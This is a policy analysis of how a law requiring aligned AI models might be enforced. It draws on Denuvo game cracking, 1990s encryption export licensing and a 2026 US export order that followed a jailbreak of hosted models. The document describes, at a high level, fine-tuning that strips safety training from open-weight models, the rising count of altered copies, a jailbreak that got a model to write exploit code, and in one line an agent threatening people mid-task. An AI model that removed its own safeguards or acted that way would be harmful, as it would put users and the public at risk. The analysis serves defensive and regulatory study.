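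*Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that hackers broke six Denuvo-protected games within a day in early September. Most of the six were old, but one hacker had cracked a new Capcom release in about a month, and another new game lost its protection almost at launch. Denuvo then sued a hacker over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a group offering a different kind of bypass had apparently shut down, after a member cited legal action as a concern. One lawsuit could have that effect because injection was the scarce need, and so few people had the skill for it that Denuvo's lawyers knew whom to go after. InternetUA says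 that game pirates had until recently depended almost entirely on a single hacker.

### Why delay is worth less to a regulator

Games earn much of their money soon after release, so a few weeks of protection cover their highest-earning period. By Volckmann's figures, a game that stays uncracked for six weeks avoids about three-quarters of the loss that a first-week crack would have caused.

A safety regulator has no such launch period to protect. Suppose that an altered model would help fraudsters at a steady rate for three years. A delay of six weeks would then prevent about 4 percent of the fraud. The rate might also rise over time, as more people find the copy and cheaper machines become able to run it. (It might fall too, if fraudsters move on to newer models, but that is hardly a success for the regulator.)

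Delay is much more useful if somebody has a specific job to finish in the meantime. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a delay only postpones the harm unless people use those weeks to repair software flaws that the model can find, because those repairs remain in place after the weights are published.

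Regulators can also sometimes tolerate less leakage than sellers can. A publisher's loss grows roughly with the number of pirates, so a publisher can tolerate a few. Much the same is true of a law against AI systems that flatter or defraud their users. But if the feared harm is a new pathogen or an attack on a power grid, a single capable user may be enough to cause it, and it makes little difference whether the altered copy has a hundred users or a million. An estimate of leakage is therefore useful only after the drafter has decided which harm the rule is meant to prevent.

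### What removing safeguards costs

Cracking Denuvo was hard, so few people could do it. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is much easier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites another experiment that cost less than $0.20, on a hosted OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune.

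Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the largest current ones must cost more to alter. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as that Llama model. If the cost rose in proportion, computing would cost about $8,000, plus staff. This is a crude extrapolation, but even if it is ten times too low, a determined company or criminal group could still afford the job, and only one of them would need to do it.

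*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues from the hosted experiment that restricting the distribution of weights does not address the weakness, which lies in fine-tuning itself. This is a fair warning to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, but it is a less convincing argument against restricting weights, since a company can stop offering that service.

Another objection is that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts this but raises concerns about highly motivated users. Tse and colleagues answer the point about skill with a version of the darknet argument, which is that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's.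 They expect misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among the better-equipped groups, because serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of money and expertise.

### How many altered copies circulate

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Other people had mostly made the copies for use on ordinary computers. An AI classifier sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so these totals are approximate. They also leave out private servers and other download sites, such as China's ModelScope.

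At least 1,055 accounts produced altered originals, and 61 percent of those accounts published only one. Repackaging was far more concentrated, as on Gnutella, with three accounts making 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but according to 10a Labs, duplicates of those copies survive elsewhere.

Production is also speeding up. Until November 2025, about 89 altered originals appeared each month. Software that automated much of the work came out that month, and the average rose to about 338. Removing safeguards no longer depends on a handful of experts, so suing producers one at a time is unlikely to achieve much. With Denuvo, by contrast, a lawsuit against one person could scare off the people behind a good part of the supply.

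The number of altered models is a poor measure of how many people use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or nearly 180 million in total. But the average can mislead because downloads are unevenly spread. According to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 percent of all downloads from the site. If altered models follow the same pattern, most have hardly any users and a few have a great many. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17 percent of the altered models as violating its content policy.

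The programs that people build on altered models are perhaps better evidence of use. 10a Labs identified 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. About 30 new programs appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the surge in altered models, and 10a Labs links it to services that let a programmer install a model with one command. Difficulty of use seems to have limited the spread more than a shortage of altered models did.

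That fits the advice Biddle and colleagues gave companies losing sales to piracy, which was to compete on convenience and price instead of adding more protection. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the programs that 10a Labs found. Some of their users might be content with an aligned model that refused fewer harmless requests. People who want malware would not be, but they would at least be easier to find among fewer ordinary users.

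An inspector looking for altered copies would also have to search among many legitimate ones. Fine-tuned models account for 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and models changed in two or more rounds account for 7 percent, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Most of these changes serve ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a language or a profession.

The harm from an altered copy depends on what the model can do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks that could cause harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. It may have slightly exceeded existing open-weight models in biology, but it did not substantially advance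 the frontier. OpenAI took this as support for releasing gpt-oss.

A test of this kind is worth requiring because it measures the model that misusers could have, not the one the developer publishes. But Tse and colleagues point out that comparing each release with earlier ones can make every release look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a drafter should assume that by about the end of next year, an altered copy will be able to do whatever the best hosted models can do today.

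### Safeguards that are harder to remove

If a developer could make safeguards as hard to remove as Denuvo once was, only a few experts might be able to produce altered copies. Most attempts add protection after the main training, for example by training the model to refuse or by trying to make it forget dangerous knowledge. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), attackers can reverse such measures with very little computation. Tse and colleagues add that the usual evaluations can overstate how durable these safeguards are.

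Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training and did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

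The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues present this result cautiously, because anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little money. The cost of good training material, however, might stop an attacker. The fairly harmless research collection used in their tests, together with its exam questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

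A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a prompt or through a search tool. An additional safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for dispositions, which is a serious weakness for a law on alignment because filtering can't be relied on to keep an altered model honest. A model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and those occur in a small share of its training text, but it needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained by another team on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

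Filtering also forces a developer to choose between a model that knows virology, which vaccine researchers want, and one that does not, or else to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. For each sensitive subject, the researchers added a small module to every layer of the model. Virology text always updated the virology modules but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model. After training, the developer can delete those modules, which removes most of the specialist knowledge. A company could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved customers and publish the weights without the modules.

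They tried this on a model of 800 million weights, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With its modules removed, the model was about as ignorant of the excluded subjects as one trained on filtered text, and about as slow to relearn them. One training run replaced five, at a fifth of the computing cost. The modules did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. On the excluded subjects, the modular model then performed like an ordinary model stopped 60 percent of the way through training. For the filtered model the figure was 85 percent. (Neither figure could fall to zero, because general text teaches a model a good deal of the language in which virologists write.)

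Regulators should not yet count on modular training. The results held for models of up to 5 billion weights, but K3 is 560 times larger. The simulated attackers had only about half a million tokens of material, and Roland and colleagues expect that attackers with more would recover some of the knowledge. The researchers also do not know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would undo the separation. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate cleanly. For example, finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

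The most practical result of this research for legislators may be a way to measure a model's resistance to attack. *DETER* (2026), which tests a method of suppressing a subject throughout training, measures resistance by how much computing power an attacker needs to make the model match one trained on everything. A law could require developers to report the cost of that computing power in dollars, along with the estimated price of the training material, and to have an outside team try to get the same result for less.

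### A procedure for estimating leakage

A drafter can make a rough estimate for any model in four steps.

1. Count the holders. For a model that stays with its developer or a short list of partners, put the number of holders into the leak formula, and add a separate allowance for any flaw that they share. If the weights are already public, assume that at least one person who wants to alter them has them.
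2. Price the alteration. Include computing, training material and staff, and compare the total with what the most determined holder would pay, not the average one. If someone has already published an altered copy, the price to everyone else is zero.
3. Price the copy. Work out the download time and the cost of a machine that can run the model. A model of 8 billion weights at 4 bits each fills 4 gigabytes, downloads in about half a minute at 1 gigabit per second and runs on a laptop. K3 takes hours to download and needs a large server.
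4. Find the scarcest of the five needs, because it limits how many people can use the copy. For a hosted model this is injection, since nobody outside has the weights. For K3 it is probably the machine, unless a company that owns one sells access to everyone else. A small open-weight model has no real bottleneck, although search and convenient packaging come closest.

The last step also gives an estimate of leakage. If 4 percent of users want a model without safeguards, half of them could find one and run it, and they use AI about as much as everyone else, leakage would be about 2 percent. The first two figures are guesses until somebody surveys users, so the drafter should repeat the calculation with high and low values and see whether that changes which enforcement option is better.

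## Licensing publication: the case of encryption

Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them, so a legislature that wants to keep unaligned copies out of circulation has good reason to require a licence before publication. The United States did this with encryption software until 2000. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. American officials feared that if good encryption spread abroad, their intelligence agencies would be unable to read the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

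### What needed a licence

Until late 1996 the State Department classed encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence. The Commerce Department then took over the licensing of non-military encryption. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the Commerce rules. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as exporting it unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Most software was exempt if it was already available to the public or from foreign companies, but encryption was not. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal.

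For commercial products, the decision usually depended on the length of the key. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits (binary digits). A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an attacker with enough computers can try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used this method to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days, using spare time on more than a hundred machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version would have taken him about 3 × 10^26 times as long. At the end of 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. It had earlier tried to get such access through the Clipper chip, a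 telephone chip whose keys the government would have held.

Any such scheme needs a list of what it covers, and Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, found a gap in this one. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, whose output nobody can turn back into the original text. Partly to show that the distinction was absurd, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that converts a hash function into an encryption system and takes up less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, his explanation of it in English, and even his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

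### PGP and the exemption for books

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He let friends distribute it free, and copies soon reached other countries. Thousands of people had the program, so it was almost certain that at least one of them would send it abroad. Customs investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and people kept copying PGP throughout. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

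Printed code was exempt from the export rules. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. Zimmermann's company did the same with a later version in 1997. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program there without breaking American law. The Ninth Circuit notes that officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan, but they kept treating printed and electronic code differently. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Commerce Department told Peter Junger, a law professor, that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code on paper, but would need a licence to send it electronically if it contained controlled software.

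Nobody could export a large AI model by printing it. At 3,000 characters a page, with one character per byte, Kimi K3 would fill about 520 million pages.

### What the courts decided

Bernstein and Junger both argued that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. The table shows how both cases proceeded. Its account of Bernstein's case comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

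| Date | Court | Decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | Federal trial court, San Francisco (Bernstein) | Source code counts as speech | The case continued; a trial court's ruling binds no other court |
| December 1996 | Same | The State Department's scheme was an unlawful prior restraint | The government had just moved licensing to the Commerce Department |
| August 1997 | Same | The Commerce rules were unlawful too | The judge suspended her order during the appeal |
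| May 1999 | Ninth Circuit, three judges (Bernstein) | Upheld the 1997 ruling by two votes to one, on narrower grounds | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never did |
| April 2000 | Sixth Circuit (Junger) | The First Amendment protects source code; the trial court must reconsider the rules, which had just changed | The ruling stands, and the parties settled |
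| July 2003 | Federal trial court, San Francisco (Bernstein) | Bernstein had no standing to sue over the new rules | The case ended without a decision on whether those rules were lawful |

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in the Bernstein case lasted less than five months and its holding was narrow, although accounts often say the case established a right to publish code. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that officials had unlimited discretion, that the 90-day deadline for a decision disappeared if they referred an application to the President, and that applicants could not go to court. The judges added that much software is surely not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. In dissent, Judge Nelson argued that encryption source code is mainly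 a tool, because most people who obtain it want to use it rather than read it.

Junger's case is the better precedent, though it decided less than his supporters wanted. The Sixth Circuit held that source code deserves protection even though it also has a function. But the court said that national security could outweigh that protection, and it did not decide whether it did in this case. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* reposts an account in which Junger explains that he settled to avoid risking this victory, although he still thought the new rules were constitutionally questionable.

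Those new rules had taken effect in January 2000. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and anyone could publish source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein still considered the rules too burdensome. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a government lawyer assured the judge that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules, and she dismissed the case because of such promises. The court record shows no settlement between Bernstein and the State Department, although an essay in Lawfare reports one.

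### Which causes would have been enough

The controls failed in two ways. Foreigners obtained strong encryption while the rules were still in force, and the government later gave up most of the rules.

Free copying alone would have been enough to cause the leakage, as PGP showed, and so would foreign supply. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. American export law could not stop Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, from giving away an encryption library he had written. That library later became OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites came to use.

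Neither cause was enough to end the licensing, which continued for more than eight years after PGP appeared. Commercial need was probably the main reason it ended. Online shops and banks needed secure connections, and American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to rivals with stronger products. Without those rivals, the companies would have had no such complaint, and the government could have satisfied the banks with exemptions, as it had begun to do in 1997, and kept the rules for everybody else.

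Constitutional law would not have been enough either. The lawsuits may well have affected the timing, since the government changed its rules shortly before the December 1996 ruling and again while the Ninth Circuit was preparing to rehear Bernstein's case. But even if the Ninth Circuit's opinion had survived, the government could have written a new licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to the courts. It could also have tried to keep licensing finished products, which companies sell as object code. The most plausible explanation for the change of 2000 is that encryption available from abroad had made the rules ineffective against determined users, while the rules still cost American companies money.

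### What the controls achieved

The controls worked for years on the products that most people used. Netscape gave Americans and Canadians a browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to download. Lotus sold an international edition of Notes, its office email program, with 64-bit keys, but each message carried 24 of those bits in a form that only the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read. The NSA therefore had to guess only 40 bits, while any other attacker had to guess all 64. Companies like these were easy for the government to find and had foreign sales to lose, and few of their customers would ever have compared key lengths.

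A licence for aligned models could influence mainstream products in the same way. It would do little to stop someone who wanted an altered model and knew where to find one, but it could change the models millions of people use by default. That may be most of what the law needs to do about flattery or routine deception, though it would help much less against someone using a model to create a new pathogen.

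The encryption rules also did damage that lasted long after 2000. Software companies had built weak export modes into their products, and many never took them out. In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. More than a third of secure websites still accepted such requests, including the NSA's public site, and a bug made several major browsers accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break that key with about $100 of rented computing, then read or change whatever passed between the browser and the site.

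Two months later an overlapping group of researchers published Logjam, an attack on a different export-grade method that did not depend on a browser bug. Each server used a large prime number to agree on a key, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. This let them compromise connections to 7 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

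The people exposed in 2015 had gained nothing from the 1990s rules, and some had been children when those rules ended. An AI law could create the same problem if it made every developer build in something unsafe, such as a switch that lets inspectors turn off safeguards. If a legislature requires such a switch, it should set a date by which companies must remove it and assign someone to check that they have.

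### A definition that caught the defenders

Thirteen years after the liberalisation, governments tried to control another kind of software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States but not China, that agree on lists of sensitive exports. In December 2013 it added tools for "intrusion software" to its lists, mainly because European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covered software that was designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracted or altered data or made a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and to technical information needed to develop it.

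That description covers spyware, but also much of the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software company. The department received hundreds of comments and withdrew the proposal to rewrite it. In December 2017, four years after adopting the definition, the Wassenaar countries exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

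The controls did have some effect on the companies they targeted. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich spyware maker, with selling its product to Turkey without a licence.

A ban on publishing or sharing models without safeguards would raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss and O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on their own filtered models were both defensive research, and other laboratories may need the altered weights to check such results. The Wassenaar countries eventually exempted certain activities. A drafter could do that from the start by allowing people to create altered models for testing and send them to named laboratories, but not post the weights publicly.

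### Licensing the weights of AI models

The United States first moved to license exports of AI weights in January 2025, with the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out, the framework exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful open one. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

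Under the encryption rules, a programmer in 1997 needed a licence to publish, whereas under the framework a developer in 2025 could have avoided needing a licence by publishing. That exemption made some sense in a rule meant to stop rivals stealing or buying American secrets. A law on alignment could not copy it, because the law would then not cover any model whose faults the developer can no longer correct.

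Existing export lists have much the same gap. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, explains that the lists can already cover an AI model designed specially for a controlled item, such as a weapon, but generally exempt software in the public domain. Brockmann adds that authorities can hardly see software transfers and may need specialised audits to prove a violation.

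Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous, would do little about misuse at home, and would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who was downloading. These objections are strong against a rule that lets a developer publish weights to some countries but not others, but weaker against a requirement to get a licence before publishing at all. Just Security proposes assessing each model's risks under independent oversight and limiting the most dangerous models to vetted researchers. If the overseer can refuse publication, this amounts to a narrow licensing scheme. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly holds that export controls can work at the right chokepoints.

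The best point at which to require a license is probably the first release of a leading model. AI is easier to license at that point than encryption was, because only a few companies can afford to develop a leading model from scratch, and officials know where they are. Zimmermann could write PGP himself, and Snuffle fitted on four pages. Export controls can also apply to a model before anyone publishes it, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's hosted models.

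Foreign supply is a harder problem than it was in the 1990s, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open weights. An American licensing requirement could not have prevented the release of Kimi K3. If Chinese developers publish models about eight months behind the best American ones, refusing to license an American model would keep its abilities out of public hands for about that long. The delay could be useful, but it would not keep unaligned models away from American users.

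*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions could make matters worse by driving users towards foreign providers and unmonitored software. It cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders said that their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that many people ignore a ban at work, but not how many more would have used the tools without one. The paper accepts that fewer users would switch if governments offered an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A licensing law would therefore work better if aligned models were cheap and easy to get, and much better if China required a similar licence.

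### Whether weights are speech

An American licensing law would also have to survive in court. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One uncertainty is whether the First Amendment covers weights at all.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on the Bernstein case and say that the Ninth Circuit denied that object code is speech, but the court left that question open. Its reasoning still gives them some support, because it stressed that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way. The best reply is that researchers do study weights, alter them and publish them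 so that colleagues can check a result. The Sixth Circuit observed that most of the public cannot read a musical score either, yet the First Amendment protects music.

Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves pure speech, because developers build them out of human expression and they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then have to apply their strictest form of review to a licence, although the essay accepts that some regulation would pass. The argument seems too broad, because a machine built from a million books need not express anything to anyone, and its developer usually cannot say what idea a given weight is meant to convey. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary from mid-2026, replies more bluntly that governments already regulate a great deal of speech.

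The most recent appeals ruling favours regulators for now. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a company challenged the state's restrictions on sharing computer code for 3D-printed guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. If other courts follow, a developer will have to show what its weights express and to whom. In August the losing side, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness, and said that the appeals courts now disagree.

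In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The Ninth Circuit's objections to the encryption rules suggest what those protections might be. A law could list the grounds for refusing a license, such as failure in a specified alignment test, and set a short deadline for the decision that officials cannot extend indefinitely. It could also let a refused developer go quickly to a judge, and make the government prove its case there.

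These protections have drawbacks. If the deadline passes before the testers have finished, the official must either refuse a model that may be safe or license one that may not be. A developer who sues may also demand to see the secret test scenarios, which would then be useless for testing the next model. But judges can examine evidence in private, and the law could count the deadline from the day the developer hands over the weights and records. Omitting the protections is riskier, because if a court struck down the licensing law for lacking them, developers could publish whatever they liked until the legislature passed a new one, and no later law could recall the weights already published.

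### Restricting research

A government could also try to intervene earlier, by controlling the research that makes powerful models possible. Mark and Scher examine a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act that would let officials classify AI research as they do nuclear secrets. They think this would be a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government would have to persuade a judge that the risk from misaligned AI meets that test.

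History offers some support for secrecy in research. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite this as evidence that withholding a single result can matter. But the physicists chose to keep quiet, so no court had to approve, and AI companies can do the same with their own discoveries.

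Compulsory secrecy would be harder to defend. A paper on a training method normally causes harm only if somebody else reads it, spends a large sum on training and then deploys the result, so the harm is difficult to call direct or immediate. Even when the government has persuaded a judge, the restriction has not always lasted. In 1979 it won an order stopping *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had published much the same information. Published weights are closer to immediate harm than a paper is, since someone with suitable hardware can run them the same day. They are also much harder for an outsider to reproduce, so a licensing law has a better chance, in court and in practice, if it covers weights but not papers.

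## Stopping a model on its developer's servers

Encryption software escaped export licensing because its users had copies of it, but customers of a hosted model have no copy to share. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The company can therefore change the model for everybody at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

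Hosting also lets a developer offer the same model to different people on different terms. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending software against attack. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with enough skill and hardware could have turned Fable into something like Mythos. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both models with export controls, the first time it had done this to an AI model.

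### From 12 June to 1 July

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, leaving its older models available.

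Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the government's position was that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and previously known, and argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

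Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that people could still get from other models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company changed before the models returned. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an AI filter, that recognises the Amazon technique and blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. When it does, Fable's users see a notice, and the older Opus 4.8 handles their request. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for its tests.

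On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

No other case in the history of software control shows a government stopping a widely used program so completely. Every customer lost access to Fable in an evening because of one letter, whereas people went on copying PGP while investigators pursued its author. Anthropic could also repair the safeguards centrally, so nobody had to persuade millions of users to install an update.

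The same repair might not work for a fault in alignment. The Amazon technique was a recognisable kind of request that a classifier could learn to catch. A filter would have less to recognise in advance if an agent started threatening people halfway through an ordinary office task. Returning to an earlier version may be safer, but it is only practical if that version still runs and has passed the same tests. A law could require developers to keep such a version ready, which would also help customers such as Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and lost access without warning.

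### Whether access counts as an export

The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which officials can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item. They had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic covered sending the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national anywhere. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export.

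Giving someone a model's weights would probably count as a release. But the weights of Fable and Mythos stayed on the developer's servers, so the legality of the order depends on whether a person who only uses a model has received its technology.

The department can argue that distillation makes access equivalent to possession, because each answer transfers a little of the technology to a foreign laboratory. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and the order covered every use of both models. To justify such a broad ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many dangerous answers through, which was in dispute.

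Harvard Law Review finds little support for the department in the regulations themselves. In 2016 the bureau that administers them explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an engineer with enough patience can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a controlled release just because someone could use them for distillation.

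One weakness of this comparison is that reconstructing source code is laborious and inefficient, whereas AI companies describe distillation as cheap and effective. The government's best evidence may be Anthropic's own repeated warnings that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them.

Critics still seem to have the better case. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The House would have had little need for the bill if the law already covered them. The letter also restricted nearly all foreigners, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China.

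No court settled whether the order was lawful. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Officials could therefore try a similar order again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

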